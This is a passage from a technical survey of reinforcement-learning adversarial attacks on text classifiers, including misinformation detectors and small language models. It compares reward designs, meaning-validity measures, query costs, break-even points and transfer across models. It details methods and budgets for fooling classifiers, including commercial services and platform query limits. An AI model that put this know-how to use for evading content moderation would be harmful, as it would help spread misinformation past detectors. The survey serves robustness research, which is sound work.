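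SDM-Attack's reward has no such check on meaning, but its fluency penalty would usually rule out nonsense. The penalty is the rise in a language model's average loss per token, so a rise of 2 would subtract twice the reward of 1 given for success. The penalty is much smaller for a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original.

### When the reward arrives

The word editors receive a reward after each edit instead of once per paraphrase, so how they measure an edit's effect also matters. ReinforceBug divides the drop in probability by the probability just before the edit, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 earns 0.33, the same as a fall from 0.90 to 0.60. A drop of a given size therefore earns more once earlier edits have lowered the probability, which probably helps to finish attacks.

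SDM-Attack's reward can favor longer attacks. The substitution that flips the label receives a reward of 1 instead of the drop in probability it causes. Leaving out the penalties, an attack that flips the label with one substitution has a return of 1. If a first substitution lowers the probability by 0.30 and a second flips the label, the return is 0.30 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.20, where 0.9 is the discount. Fang and colleagues say the discount encourages shorter attacks, but here the longer attack has a higher return whenever the first drop exceeds 0.10. The penalties on fluency and similarity may correct this, since a second substitution usually adds to them.

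Adding the last drop to the bonus would correct this more reliably. If both attacks end at a probability of 0.40, the short one would return 1.50 and the long one 0.30 + 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.38.

### How much extra to give for success

Only a change of label counts as success, and the systems differ in the bonus they add for it, from none to a very large one. Roth and colleagues' reward is the same for the useful edit and the successful text, because both reach the cap. ReinforceBug's reward for the successful text is about 100 times its reward for the useful edit.

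SDM-Attack's bonus is about three times its reward for the useful edit. This seems a workable compromise between rewarding only a loss of confidence and letting a few successes dominate each update, but no one has compared bonuses of different sizes within one of these systems.

### What is left with label-only access

With label-only access, the victim's probability for the true label is in effect either 1 or 0. TPRL would then give 0.40 to the useful edit, 0.50 to the copy, 0.55 to the nonsense and 0.95 to the successful text, so the useful edit now ranks last. Until the policy finds a text that flips the label, it can increase its reward only by improving mutual implication, which is easiest to do by copying the input.

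Roth and colleagues' reward would be 10 for a valid success and 0 for everything else. This would remove the flaw in the cap, since lowering the victim's confidence would no longer be rewarded, but the policy would learn nothing until it succeeded.

Label-only feedback would affect ReinforceBug more, because it keeps an edit only if the victim's score falls. It would discard every edit that didn't flip the label by itself, so it could never build an attack from several small changes. SDM-Attack would have similar trouble choosing among synonyms, and its penalties would discourage edits without any reward for progress to offset them.

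Of the five, only Zang and colleagues tested a label-only version, and they started it from a policy trained on a substitute victim.

### Do similarity scores measure meaning?

All these rewards depend on measuring meaning accurately. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the clearest evidence that common settings for these measures are too loose. Morris and colleagues asked people whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning "agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. In one successful TextFooler attack, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

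Their stricter version of TextFooler, which requires a similarity of at least 0.90 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, earned better ratings but rarely succeeded:

| Texts | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Success, original limits | Success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
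| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Under the same strict limits, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences, hardly more than TextFooler's 10.6%, so a weak search doesn't explain the low success rates. Success on these sentences rose to 52.9% without the limit on individual words, but only to 28.7% without the sentence-level limit.

This is a warning for attacks that rely on sentence-level scores, as the paraphrasers do, but the threshold of 0.98 can't be applied to them directly. Replacing one word leaves most of a sentence intact, so the similarity score should be very high, while a faithful paraphrase may share few words with the original. Morris and colleagues do not establish how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning and grammar.

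For paraphrases, cosine similarity can even put attacks in the wrong order. Kassem and Saad's results on SST-2 allow a comparison of two automatic measures with human judgement. The automatic scores here are averages over their five victims:

| Attack | Cosine similarity | Mutual implication | Valid according to human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 72% of 36 |
| SCPN | 0.72 | 0.72 | 51.5% of 33 |
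| StyleAdv | 0.74 | 0.53 | 32.2% of 31 |

Mutual implication ranks the attacks in the same order as the human judges, and cosine similarity reverses that order. Each measure is biased towards one attack, since StyleAdv chooses its output by cosine similarity and TPRL was trained with PPO on mutual implication. The judges' ranking still favours mutual implication, but the test was small, with only three attacks and 100 texts.

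Other researchers have also found problems with the usual scores. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) argues that neither BERTScore nor cosine similarity reflects the quality of adversarial texts, partly because replacing an adjective with its opposite can leave the score high. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) reports that automatic measures agreed poorly with human judgement in an earlier competition on adversarial texts. For that reason, two linguists in the 2024 study compared pairs of altered texts and chose the one that better preserved the meaning.

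### What human judges found

The learned attacks on classifiers have had only small human evaluations:

| Attack and texts | Label kept | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, financial news | 59% | search-based attack 50%, plain paraphraser 100% |
| TPRL, SST-2 film reviews | 72% | SCPN 51.5%, StyleAdv 32.2% |
| SDM-Attack, IMDB reviews | 90% | unaltered texts 95%, TextFooler 84%, BERT-Attack 83% |
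| SDM-Attack, MNLI sentence pairs | 79% | unaltered texts 88%, TextFooler 77%, BERT-Attack 77% |

The rates in the table can't be compared between studies, because the judges answered different questions about different kinds of text.

Roth and colleagues used 41 original news fragments on which both the trained paraphraser and the search-based attack had succeeded. Three judges, who were co-authors but didn't know which system had produced each text, decided by majority vote whether the likely effect on the share price had changed. The plain paraphraser had succeeded on only 18 of the 41 fragments, so its 100% label preservation comes from a smaller and perhaps easier set. The gap between the trained paraphraser's 59% and the search's 50% is weak evidence that the trained paraphraser preserves labels better. The fall from the plain paraphraser's 100% to 59% is stronger evidence that training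 made it worse at preserving them.

It is unclear what TPRL's annotators were asked. Kassem and Saad write that three annotators decided whether each text's sentiment matched the original's, but under the printed instructions, annotators judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and partial equivalence counts as a yes. Two sentences can partly agree in meaning and still express different sentiments. Even if the reported result is accepted as a measure of validity, 26 valid texts out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 84%.

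Fang and colleagues' study has the best baseline, because its three crowdworkers also judged unaltered texts. They disagreed with the dataset's label on 5% of the original IMDB reviews and 12% of the original MNLI pairs, so the attack accounts for only part of the disagreement on altered texts. But before averaging, Fang and colleagues removed ratings that differed widely. This may have made the attacks look better, because judges are most likely to disagree about texts that an attack has made ambiguous. SDM-Attack's lead over TextFooler on IMDB could also be due to chance if each figure comes from about 100 texts.

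A much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covers only search-based attacks. Its 378 participants judged texts from nine word-substitution attacks on sentiment classifiers. They chose the correct label for 88.8% of original texts and 71.9% of adversarial ones, and identified 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer.

The rate was 85.9% for TextFooler, close to the rate for original texts, but 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for both BAE and CLARE. BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE use a language model to suggest words that fit the context, which may explain why their texts so often changed sentiment. In "the acting was ___", for example, "terrible" fits as well as "superb". SDM-Attack draws its synonyms from the same kind of embedding as TextFooler, so this problem is probably less severe for it.

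TextFooler's good result here is consistent with its poor meaning ratings. Jin and colleagues themselves treat an unchanged human label, similar meaning and fluent language as three separate requirements. A review can remain clearly positive even if its details change or it becomes ungrammatical. A test of a sentiment classifier may need only an unchanged human label, but an attacker who wants to convey a specific message also needs similar meaning.

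### Language models as judges

Newer work often uses a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared one such judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, with two people on 150 examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 between the judge and one person, 0.639 between the judge and the other, and 0.634 between the two people.

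The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other. A kappa of 0.64 would still mean that two judges disagreed on 18% of the texts if each accepted half of them.

The wording of the question affects models' ratings as well as people's. Kassem and Saad asked GPT-3.5 to rate how "similar" paraphrases were to their originals. It gave one of the top two ratings to 52% of TPRL's texts, 45% of SCPN's and 22% of StyleAdv's. The order matches the human judgements, but the gap between TPRL and SCPN is much smaller. Morris and colleagues warn against asking people about similarity, because they may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

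A judge that works well for evaluation may still be a poor reward. The texts behind the kappa figures did not come from a policy trained to get past that judge. Such a policy could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as with the smaller models in Roth and colleagues' constraints. It would be safer to train with one judge, evaluate with another, and have people check a sample.

### Why success and validity can't simply be multiplied

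Roth and colleagues' 88.1% success rate on financial news is the share of originals for which at least one of 48 paraphrases worked. The 59% figure for texts that kept their label is a share of individual paraphrases, and comes from a run with a different decoding method. Multiplying the two to get 52% therefore does not give the attack's real success rate.

Suppose each original has six successful paraphrases, and each paraphrase has an independent 59% chance of being valid. At least one would be valid for 99.5% of the originals, and the true success rate would be close to 88%. If the six were always all valid or all invalid, the true rate would be 52%. The published figures aren't enough to tell where the true rate falls between these two values. The 59% also comes from a human check of only those originals that two attacks had both altered successfully, so it may not apply to the rest.

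Measuring validity on all of an attack's outputs would cause a different error, because the texts that fool the victim are often those that changed most. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people wrote word-substitution attacks by hand. Only 58% of their successful texts kept the original sentiment, compared with 90% of the unsuccessful ones.

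Multiplying the success rate by the share of successes that keep their label makes sense if the attack returns one text per original and people judge a random sample of its successes. SDM-Attack on IMDB nearly meets these conditions, and its product is 91.4% × 90%, or about 82%. This figure is only approximate, because the judges also rejected the labels of some unaltered reviews. For an attack that returns many texts, an evaluator could have the attack choose one text per original before anyone judges it, and count a success only if that text both fools the victim model and keeps its label.

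## How many queries learned and search-based attacks need

Published comparisons usually count queries per attacked text and leave out the queries used to train an attack policy. This can make a trained policy seem to need far fewer queries than it does.

The break-even number of texts is the number a policy must attack before its training pays for itself:

N = training queries / (search's queries per text − policy's queries per text)

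If training takes 100,000 queries, and the policy then needs 50 queries per text while a search needs 250, the policy saves 200 queries per text and makes up for its training after 500 texts. A policy that needs as many queries per text as the search never makes up for its training. This calculation also assumes that the two attacks are equally successful, which they rarely are.

### The cost of training a paraphraser

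Roth and colleagues compared their trained paraphraser with nine searches under the same five constraints. The table shows four of them, with the average number of queries per text:

| Attack | Film reviews: success | Queries | Financial news: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 65.2% | 53 | 60.4% | 76 |
| TextFooler | 67.7% | 52 | 50.9% | 72 |
| Genetic search | 86.9% | 512 | 76.1% | 860 |
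| Strongest search | 93.9% | 976 | 91.2% | 1,331 |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% | 48 | 88.1% | 48 |

The strongest search can add, delete, and replace words, using edits suggested by a language model. On film reviews, the paraphraser nearly matched the genetic search's success rate with less than a tenth of the queries.

Roth and colleagues don't give a total for training queries, but their settings imply an upper limit. Each epoch on film reviews needs:

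- 2,972 queries for one new paraphrase of each training text;
- 142,656 queries for the 48 paraphrases per training text that set the baseline;
- 17,616 queries for 48 paraphrases of each of the 367 validation texts.

That makes about 163,000 queries per epoch, or fewer if the attack skips paraphrases that fail a constraint. Training stopped when success on the validation texts fell below its running median, or after 100 epochs at the latest. The actual number of epochs is unknown, so this table gives the break-even number of reviews for three possible lengths:

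| Compared with | Queries saved per review | 1 epoch | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest search | 928 | 180 | 3,500 | 18,000 |
| Genetic search | 464 | 350 | 7,000 | 35,000 |
| TextFooler | 4 | 41,000 | 820,000 | 4.1 million |

These figures are for a single training run. An attacker who trains three policies and keeps the best, as Roth and colleagues did, needs about three times as many reviews to break even. On their test set of only 359 reviews, the paraphraser saved about 167,000 queries compared with the genetic search, roughly the number used in one epoch of training.

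The comparison with TextFooler is less straightforward because TextFooler failed on almost a third of the reviews. Extra queries wouldn't help, since it stops when it runs out of words to replace, so an attacker who needs a success rate of 85% can't use it.

The paraphraser's 48 queries are also more than it needs. The searches stop at their first success, but the paraphraser always submits all 48 paraphrases. On average, 19.6 of them succeed, or about 23 on reviews where any succeed. An attacker who submitted them in random order and stopped at the first success would need about two queries on a typical review of this kind. The average would be about nine after including the 14.5% of reviews where all 48 fail. This estimate is somewhat low, because some reviews have only one or two successful paraphrases. With nine queries per review, the break-even number against TextFooler falls from 41,000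 to about 3,800 for each epoch of training.

On financial news, training takes at most about 75,000 queries per epoch, and the searches need more queries per text. The policy therefore makes up for its training queries sooner. For each epoch of training, it has to attack about 90 texts to match the genetic search in total queries, and about 3,100 to match TextFooler. But training could last up to 200 epochs.

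Question classification gives the opposite result. BAE needed only 32 queries per question against a BERT classifier, so a paraphraser that always uses 48 can't use fewer queries overall, however many questions it attacks. The paraphraser did succeed more often, on 95.8% of questions compared with 88.5% for BAE.

Almost nine-tenths of the training queries on film reviews are used to compute the baseline. PPO's value network provides a baseline without querying the victim, so it could greatly reduce the number of training queries. TPRL, the PPO paraphraser, submits one paraphrase per text in each epoch. If Kassem and Saad trained it on all 6,920 training sentences in SST-2 for 30 epochs, it used about 208,000 queries, a quarter more than the upper limit for a single epoch of Roth and colleagues' training. After training, TPRL needs one query per sentence, while StyleAdv needs 50, so their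 total query counts, including TPRL's training, would be equal after about 4,200 sentences. However, StyleAdv fooled most victims more often than TPRL did.

### XARELLO, which learns first and then attacks

XARELLO, the policy that Przybyła and colleagues trained against misinformation detectors, first learns the victim's weaknesses in an adaptation phase. In the attack phase, its parameters stay fixed and it applies what it has learned to new texts.

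The Q in Q-learning is the estimated total reward for making an edit and then continuing with the best edits the attack can find. After each edit, the attack compares this estimate with a target:

target = r + γ × (highest Q for any edit to the new text)

Here r is the reward for the edit and γ is 0.5. Suppose an edit lowers the victim's score for the original label by 0.10, and the best next edit has an estimated value of 0.60. The target is 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.40. If the earlier estimate was 0.20, training raises it towards 0.40.

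A BERT encoder represents each token in its context, and a separate set of word embeddings represents the possible replacements. Small additional layers use both to estimate a score for each possible edit. This scoring doesn't query the victim model, so the attack needs only one query to check the edit it chooses.

Adaptation lasts 20 epochs. In each epoch, the attack makes five attempts on every training text, with up to five edits per attempt. All edits are random at first, and the share of random edits falls to 10% over the first 30% of training. After every epoch, the attack tests the current network on 400 held-out texts, and the attack phase uses the version that needed the fewest edits on them.

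In the attack phase, the fixed network starts with attempts of at most five edits, and the limit rises in later attempts, ending with one of at most 50. The limits are five times higher for articles and discussion threads.

Przybyła and colleagues compared XARELLO with BERT-Attack against three victims. One was Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters. The table gives success rates for BERT and Gemma, with average queries per text in brackets:

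| Task | Victim | BERT-Attack | XARELLO, trained | Break-even, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | BERT | 69.7% (80) | 96.2% (30) | 33,000 texts |
| | Gemma | 72.4% (78) | 98.6% (15) | 27,000 |
| Fact-checking | BERT | 77.0% (147) | 99.5% (7) | 13,000 |
| | Gemma | 83.2% (192) | 99.5% (7) | 9,700 |
| Rumours | BERT | 43.9% (774) | 43.6% (632) | 7,300 |
| | Gemma | 72.5% (703) | 49.2% (539) | 6,300 |
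| Biased news | BERT | 96.5% (648) | 58.3% (564) | 21,000 |
| | Gemma | 90.5% (943) | 75.7% (374) | 3,200 |

The last column uses the maximum number of queries adaptation could take. For fact-checking, this is 3,200 texts × 25 edits × 20 epochs = 1.6 million, plus 200,000 for the held-out texts, or 1.8 million in total. The propaganda and rumour datasets are smaller, so their maximums are about 1.7 million and 1.0 million.

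The actual number of queries was below the limit because an attempt ends as soon as it succeeds. Even if every attempt succeeded with its first edit, fact-checking would take 360,000 queries. The break-even point against BERT-Attack on the BERT victim is therefore between about 2,600 and 13,000 texts. On articles and threads, most attempts used nearly all their edits, so the number of queries was probably close to the limit.

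The low break-even number for biased news on Gemma is misleading, since XARELLO succeeded less often than BERT-Attack there. The two short-text tasks better support training, because XARELLO succeeded more often and used fewer queries. It did best on rumours against the third victim, an older recurrent network, where it raised success from 79.0% to 97.3% and cut the average from 986 queries to 84. At that rate, the queries saved would offset those used in training after at most about 1,150 threads.

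In the main test by Przybyła and colleagues, XARELLO succeeded more often against the recurrent network than against Gemma on all four tasks. They nevertheless call Gemma the most vulnerable of the three victims to XARELLO.

Training accounts for only part of the saving in queries. On fact-checking against BERT, the untrained version needed 74 queries per text, half as many as BERT-Attack, and training cut that by another 67. Compared with the untrained version, the trained one can take as many as 27,000 texts to break even, about twice the number in the table.

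Adaptation might need fewer queries if the network learned more from each one. XARELLO stores its 4,000 most recent edits and samples 16 of them for an update after every 16 new edits, so it trains on each edit about once on average. A PPO attack that makes ten passes over its data trains on each edit ten times before discarding it.

Przybyła and colleagues argue that their test is more realistic because a platform is more likely to accept five similar messages in a row than 133. On fact-checking against the recurrent network, XARELLO needs five queries on average and BERT-Attack needs 133. But during adaptation, an attacker may submit up to 25 versions of the same text in every epoch. Przybyła and colleagues assume that the attacker already has experience with the classifier, as an established disinformation group might.

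### Learning within one sentence

Learning to Attack has no training queries to recover when it has score access, because it starts a new policy for every sentence. Any saving begins with the first text. In the table, the first number is the average for a rival search and the second is the average for Zang and colleagues' attack with the same source of substitutes:

| Rival | ALBERT, film reviews | XLNet, news topics | RoBERTa, sentence pairs | Microsoft service, film reviews |
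|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 366 → 84 | 640 → 78 | 228 → 48 | 28 → 18 |
| Greedy search | 101 → 93 | 173 → 153 | 86 → 47 | 100 → 58 |
| Particle swarm | 178 → 81 | 212 → 93 | 72 → 39 | 65 → 54 |

The PPO-trained policy needs far fewer queries than the genetic search, but only about 9% fewer than the greedy search on ALBERT and 11% fewer on XLNet. An attacker who already has a greedy search would therefore save few queries on these models by switching.

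The learned attack averaged 28 to 70 queries on the first three victims when it could see only labels and started from a policy trained on a substitute victim. The adapted genetic and swarm searches needed 66 to 557. On a commercial sentiment service, the genetic search needed slightly fewer queries than the learned attack (29 against 34).

These averages may exclude failed attacks. If one sentence in ten failed after using the full limit of 1,000 queries, the failures would add 100 to the average, which is more than most of the learned attack's totals. Excluding failures can make a weak attack appear to need few queries, because the average then covers only the easy sentences on which it succeeded. That might explain why the genetic search averaged 28 queries on Microsoft's service and 366 on ALBERT.

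Zang and colleagues also report that the Microsoft service charged about $0.20 per 100 queries in 2020 and took one second per query. At those rates, the genetic search in Roth and colleagues' test would cost about $1 per review, and the trained paraphraser about 10 cents. One epoch of training would cost up to $330 and take 45 hours if the attacker sent one query at a time. A hundred epochs would cost up to $33,000 and take about six months.

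### Why running time is a poor substitute

Sabir and colleagues measured how long ReinforceBug took instead of how many queries it used. These are the times for all the held-out texts in each dataset:

| Data | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 32 h 15 min | 51 h 8 min | 42 h 56 min |
| Tweets | 47 min | 1 h 34 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Yelp reviews | 39 h 27 min | 64 h 17 min | 61 h 27 min |
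| Comments | 9 h 23 min | 15 h 19 min | 11 h 57 min |

ReinforceBug took between half and two-thirds as long as TextFooler. The table excludes training, which ran for 30 episodes on more than twice as many texts, so training probably took far longer than the time ReinforceBug saved on one held-out set.

An attack's running time includes the victim's calculations and the attack's own, such as checks on similarity and grammar, so times measured in the laboratory can mislead about which attack is faster against an online service. In a hypothetical example, attack A makes 50 queries and 500 checks per text, attack B makes 200 queries and 100 checks, and each check takes 0.1 seconds. If the victim runs locally and answers in 0.01 seconds, A takes about 50 seconds and B takes 12. If the victim is an online service that takes one second per answer, A takes 100 seconds and B takes 210, and A is also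 cheaper.

The published times also depend on the hardware and on how many texts the program processes at once, so they are weak evidence of which attack used more queries. XARELLO's adaptation took 18 to 42 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and Roth and colleagues' training took 4 to 64 hours on an older graphics processor.

SDM-Attack's training time of 2 to 16 hours is just as hard to interpret, but its design allows a rough estimate of its query count. It tries up to 50 synonyms for each word it replaces, using one query per synonym, so three replacements in a 20-word review take about 150 queries, compared with 170 for TextFooler. SDM-Attack's trained word finder saves only the 20 queries that TextFooler uses to rank the words.

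Training once on 2,500 such reviews would take about 375,000 queries, and SDM-Attack would have to attack almost 19,000 reviews to save that many. It would need fewer reviews if it replaced fewer words. On the film-review sentences in *Modeling Adversarial Attack on Pre-trained Language Models as Sequential Decision Making*, it changed 12.3% of words, while TextFooler changed 15.8%. At those rates, SDM-Attack would save about 35 more queries on a 20-word review and make up for its training after about 6,800 reviews. But it uses most of its queries to choose synonyms, which it doesn't learn to do.

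### Label-only searches with a fixed budget

An average number of queries can hide large differences between texts. If an attack needs 20 queries for one text and 980 for another, its average is 500, but a service that allows 100 queries per text would stop it only on the second. Two label-only searches from 2026, PivotAttack and OASIS, use fixed query budgets instead.

PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, can use up to 100 queries per text. It first looks for a group of words that keeps the label the same when the other words are masked at random, adding words to the group until the label stays the same at least 85% of the time. In one film review, "great" isn't enough to keep the label, but "great" and "character" together are, so the attack replaces those two words. Finding the group can take 80 of the 100 queries, leaving 20 for testing replacements.

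PivotAttack uses many queries to choose a group of words, but this step raises its success rate only moderately. Against a recurrent network, the attack succeeded on 16.8% of Yelp reviews and 50.6% of film-review sentences, compared with 13.7% and 46.0% when the group was chosen at random.

OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, has 1,000 queries per text, which the three attacks in its sequence (HQAAttack, VIWHard and TextHacker) share. Both searches were tested on Qwen2.5, a small language model, used either with only a prompt or after fine-tuning for the task:

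| Victim | Attack | SST-2 (8 words) | Yahoo questions (151 words) | Yelp reviews (133 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | PivotAttack, 100 queries | 32.4% | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| | OASIS, 1,000 queries | 44.8% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | PivotAttack, 100 queries | 29.6% | 46.2% | 3.9% |
| | OASIS, 1,000 queries | 42.0% | 56.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5, prompt only | PivotAttack, 100 queries | 52.6% | 93.5% | 16.1% |
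| | OASIS, 1,000 queries | 48.7% | 51.5% | 40.1% |

The lengths are averages for each dataset. The query budget seems to matter most on Yelp. LeapAttack, an older search that appears in both studies, succeeded on 3.4% of Yelp reviews with 100 queries against the fine-tuned model and on 58.8% with 1,000. On SST-2 it rose only from 25.1% to 35.4%. The two studies had different quality limits, so the query budget may not explain all of the change. Still, 100 queries are too few to delete each word of an average Yelp review once.

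PivotAttack's 93.5% success rate on Yahoo questions is much less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the 23.7% of questions that Qwen2.5, given only a prompt, sorted into the right one of ten topics. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 raised its accuracy to 64.0% and cut PivotAttack's success rate to 46.2%. Liang and colleagues also tested Gemma 3, another small language model, with only a prompt. It classified only 19.6% of the Yahoo questions correctly, and PivotAttack succeeded on 88.7% of those.

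OASIS also requires a one-time genetic search to choose its sequence of attacks. Each test of a candidate sequence takes up to 1,000 queries on each of 100 film reviews. The search can make 330 such tests, although seven attacks allow only 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 different sequences of three. Testing every sequence once would take at most 21 million queries. All of these queries go to a local BERT classifier, so the search takes computing time but no victim queries.

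Nobody has compared a trained policy with PivotAttack or OASIS using the same victims, constraints and budget. Learning to Attack's label-only averages of 28 to 70 queries are below a budget of 100, but Zang and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries and let the attack change up to 25% of the words, whereas OASIS allows only 10%.

### When each approach is cheaper

For a one-off robustness test on a few hundred or a few thousand texts, a search will usually need fewer queries in total. A policy needs fewer when the attacker has tens of thousands of short texts, the victim stays the same, and the alternative is a search that uses many queries per text. If the victim runs on the attacker's own computer, computing time may matter more than the number of queries. A policy may also be worth training for its higher success rate, even if it never saves as many queries as its training used.

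A daily limit on queries doesn't change the break-even number, but it can delay a trained policy's first attack by months. Suppose a service accepts 10,000 queries a day and the attacker trains Roth and colleagues' paraphraser for 20 epochs. Training alone could take almost 11 months. The genetic search, at 20 reviews a day, could attack about 6,400 in that time. The paraphraser would then attack about 208 a day and pass the search's total after another month.

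If a platform blocks a user after ten versions of one message, BERT-Attack can't make its 147 queries on a fact-checking text, but XARELLO will often succeed within the limit. The break-even point between them then no longer matters, because BERT-Attack isn't usable. But the attacker still has to train the policy somewhere, and XARELLO's adaptation could exceed the same limit on its first training text.

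Changes to the victim favour search-based attacks because they store nothing that could go out of date. A learned policy must save as many queries as its training used before the victim changes again. If that takes 7,000 texts and the victim's owner retrains the classifier every month, the attacker must attack more than 7,000 texts a month to benefit. If the old policy still works well enough to be updated with a quarter of the original training, each later update saves as many queries as it used after 1,750 texts.

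Testing several victims also takes many queries. Przybyła and colleagues trained 12 policies, one for each combination of three victims and four tasks, which could have taken up to 19 million queries in all. They then used each policy to attack only about 400 texts.

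## How well attacks transfer to new texts, datasets and models

Przybyła and colleagues would not have needed 12 policies if one policy worked on several victim models. Attackers can reuse earlier work in two ways. In example transfer, they take a text made to attack one victim and submit it to another model. In policy transfer, they run a trained policy on texts, datasets or victims that it wasn't trained on. The policy then produces new altered texts, usually by querying the new victim.

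### Finished texts tested on other models

Sabir and colleagues also tested each attack's adversarial texts on the three other networks they had trained on each dataset. The table shows how often the texts fooled those networks. CNNs are convolutional networks, and the BiLSTM is a recurrent network.

| Data | Other model | ReinforceBug | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Character CNN | 47.3% | 47.0% | 51.0% |
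| | Word CNN | 27.5% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| | BiLSTM | 16.3% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| Tweets | Character CNN | 53.5% | 24.0% | 11.7% |
| | Word CNN | 42.6% | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| | BiLSTM | 52.0% | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Yelp reviews | Character CNN | 34.0% | 25.6% | 21.8% |
| | Word CNN | 37.2% | 22.5% | 21.6% |
| | Recurrent CNN | 34.5% | 27.1% | 24.5% |
| Comments | Character CNN | 70.3% | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| | Word CNN | 64.9% | 59.8% | 43.8% |
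| | Recurrent CNN | 72.2% | 52.9% | 42.5% |
| Average | | 46.0% | 36.8% | 31.9% |

ReinforceBug did better than TextFooler on all 12 models, by 0.3 to 29.5 points. The rates may be too high. The word CNN for comments classifies only 69% of unaltered comments correctly, and Sabir and colleagues don't say whether they excluded the ones it got wrong.

Transfer rates also depend on which texts each attack altered successfully. TextFooler succeeded less often than ReinforceBug on every dataset, so its successes were probably the easier texts, which should fool other models more readily. They did so less often, which makes ReinforceBug's lead more convincing. TextBugger succeeded on more of the training tweets than ReinforceBug (66.0% against 15.0%), so its lower transfer rate may partly reflect harder texts. On average, 30.8% of TextBugger's texts fooled another model, compared with 49.4% of ReinforceBug's.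 If these are shares of each attack's successes, TextBugger fooled another model on about 20% of all the training tweets and ReinforceBug on about 7%.

It is unclear how much of ReinforceBug's lead over TextFooler comes from the learned policy. ReinforceBug can make typos, and a word like "stanard" is probably outside the vocabulary of any word-level model. But TextBugger also makes typos, and its texts transferred worst on average, so typos alone can't explain the lead.

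ReinforceBug's word list, which the attack makes before PPO training begins, is a more likely explanation for the transfer to other networks. It contains words that affect the victim model in many texts. The other networks learned from the same training data, so they probably rely on many of the same words.

ReinforceBug's texts also left the original victim model more confident in the wrong label, at 73% on average against 65% for TextFooler's. A text that barely fools one model is less likely to fool another. However, the gap in confidence was largest on emails, where ReinforceBug's lead in transfer was smallest.

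PPO may still have helped, by favouring replacements that work in many texts, but without results for an untrained policy this remains unclear too.

### New texts and new datasets

Sabir and colleagues show that their policy transfers to held-out texts from the same four test sets. They call these texts "unseen datasets", but the results don't show transfer to new datasets.

ReinforceBug would probably perform poorly on a different kind of text, because its policy can only change words on its list. For example, a policy trained on emails could replace "click" and "attached", but those words would rarely appear in film reviews.

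SDM-Attack is better suited to this test because its word finder takes the text as input. Fang and colleagues trained the finder on Yelp reviews and used it to attack IMDB film reviews, and the attack succeeded on 85.8% of them. With an untrained finder it succeeded on 56.1%, so the synonym search accounts for most of the success, and training on Yelp added 29.7 points.

Fang and colleagues' main result for a finder trained on IMDB itself is 91.4%. By that figure, training on IMDB added 35.3 points, and training on Yelp gave 84% of that benefit. This comparison is rough because the main results and the transfer test may come from different training runs or settings. Even finders used on their own dataset did worse in the transfer test than in the main results.

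This is good evidence that the finder learned something general about reviews. But transfer between Yelp and IMDB is easy, because both consist of long English reviews with two sentiment labels, and words like "great" and "awful" matter in both. A finder trained on reviews might be much less useful for attacking a spam filter.

### One policy and several classifiers

Kassem and Saad describe TPRL's policy as universal, meaning that a policy trained against one classifier is useful for others. But they didn't measure how often its paraphrases fool the others. They added the paraphrases to another classifier's training data and measured its accuracy on ordinary test texts. The table shows the change in accuracy on SST-2, in percentage points:

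| Policy trained against | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +0.27 | +0.66 | −0.99 | – | +0.49 |
| BERT-large | +0.16 | +1.15 | +0.11 | +1.21 | +1.26 |
| RoBERTa-base | −0.82 | +1.81 | −0.34 | – | +0.71 |
| RoBERTa-large | +0.99 | +0.93 | – | +0.99 | +0.71 |
| DeBERTa | +0.05 | +1.81 | −0.22 | +1.76 | +0.93 |

Texts made against a different classifier raised a classifier's accuracy by 0.63 points on average, compared with 0.60 points for texts made against the same classifier. None of the five classifiers gained the most from the texts made against it.

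Kassem and Saad take such results as a sign that the policy generalises, but the same results could arise if paraphrases were simply good extra training data, whichever classifier they were meant to fool. The SST-5 results point to this second explanation, since the plain paraphraser's texts helped about as much as TPRL's without targeting any classifier. The gains were also less consistent on AG News, where training on texts meant to fool another classifier raised accuracy in only 12 of 20 cases and in one case lowered DeBERTa's by 2.9 points.

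Kassem and Saad could have tested transfer directly. They already had the five classifiers and their policies, so they only needed to submit each policy's paraphrases to the other four classifiers and count the errors.

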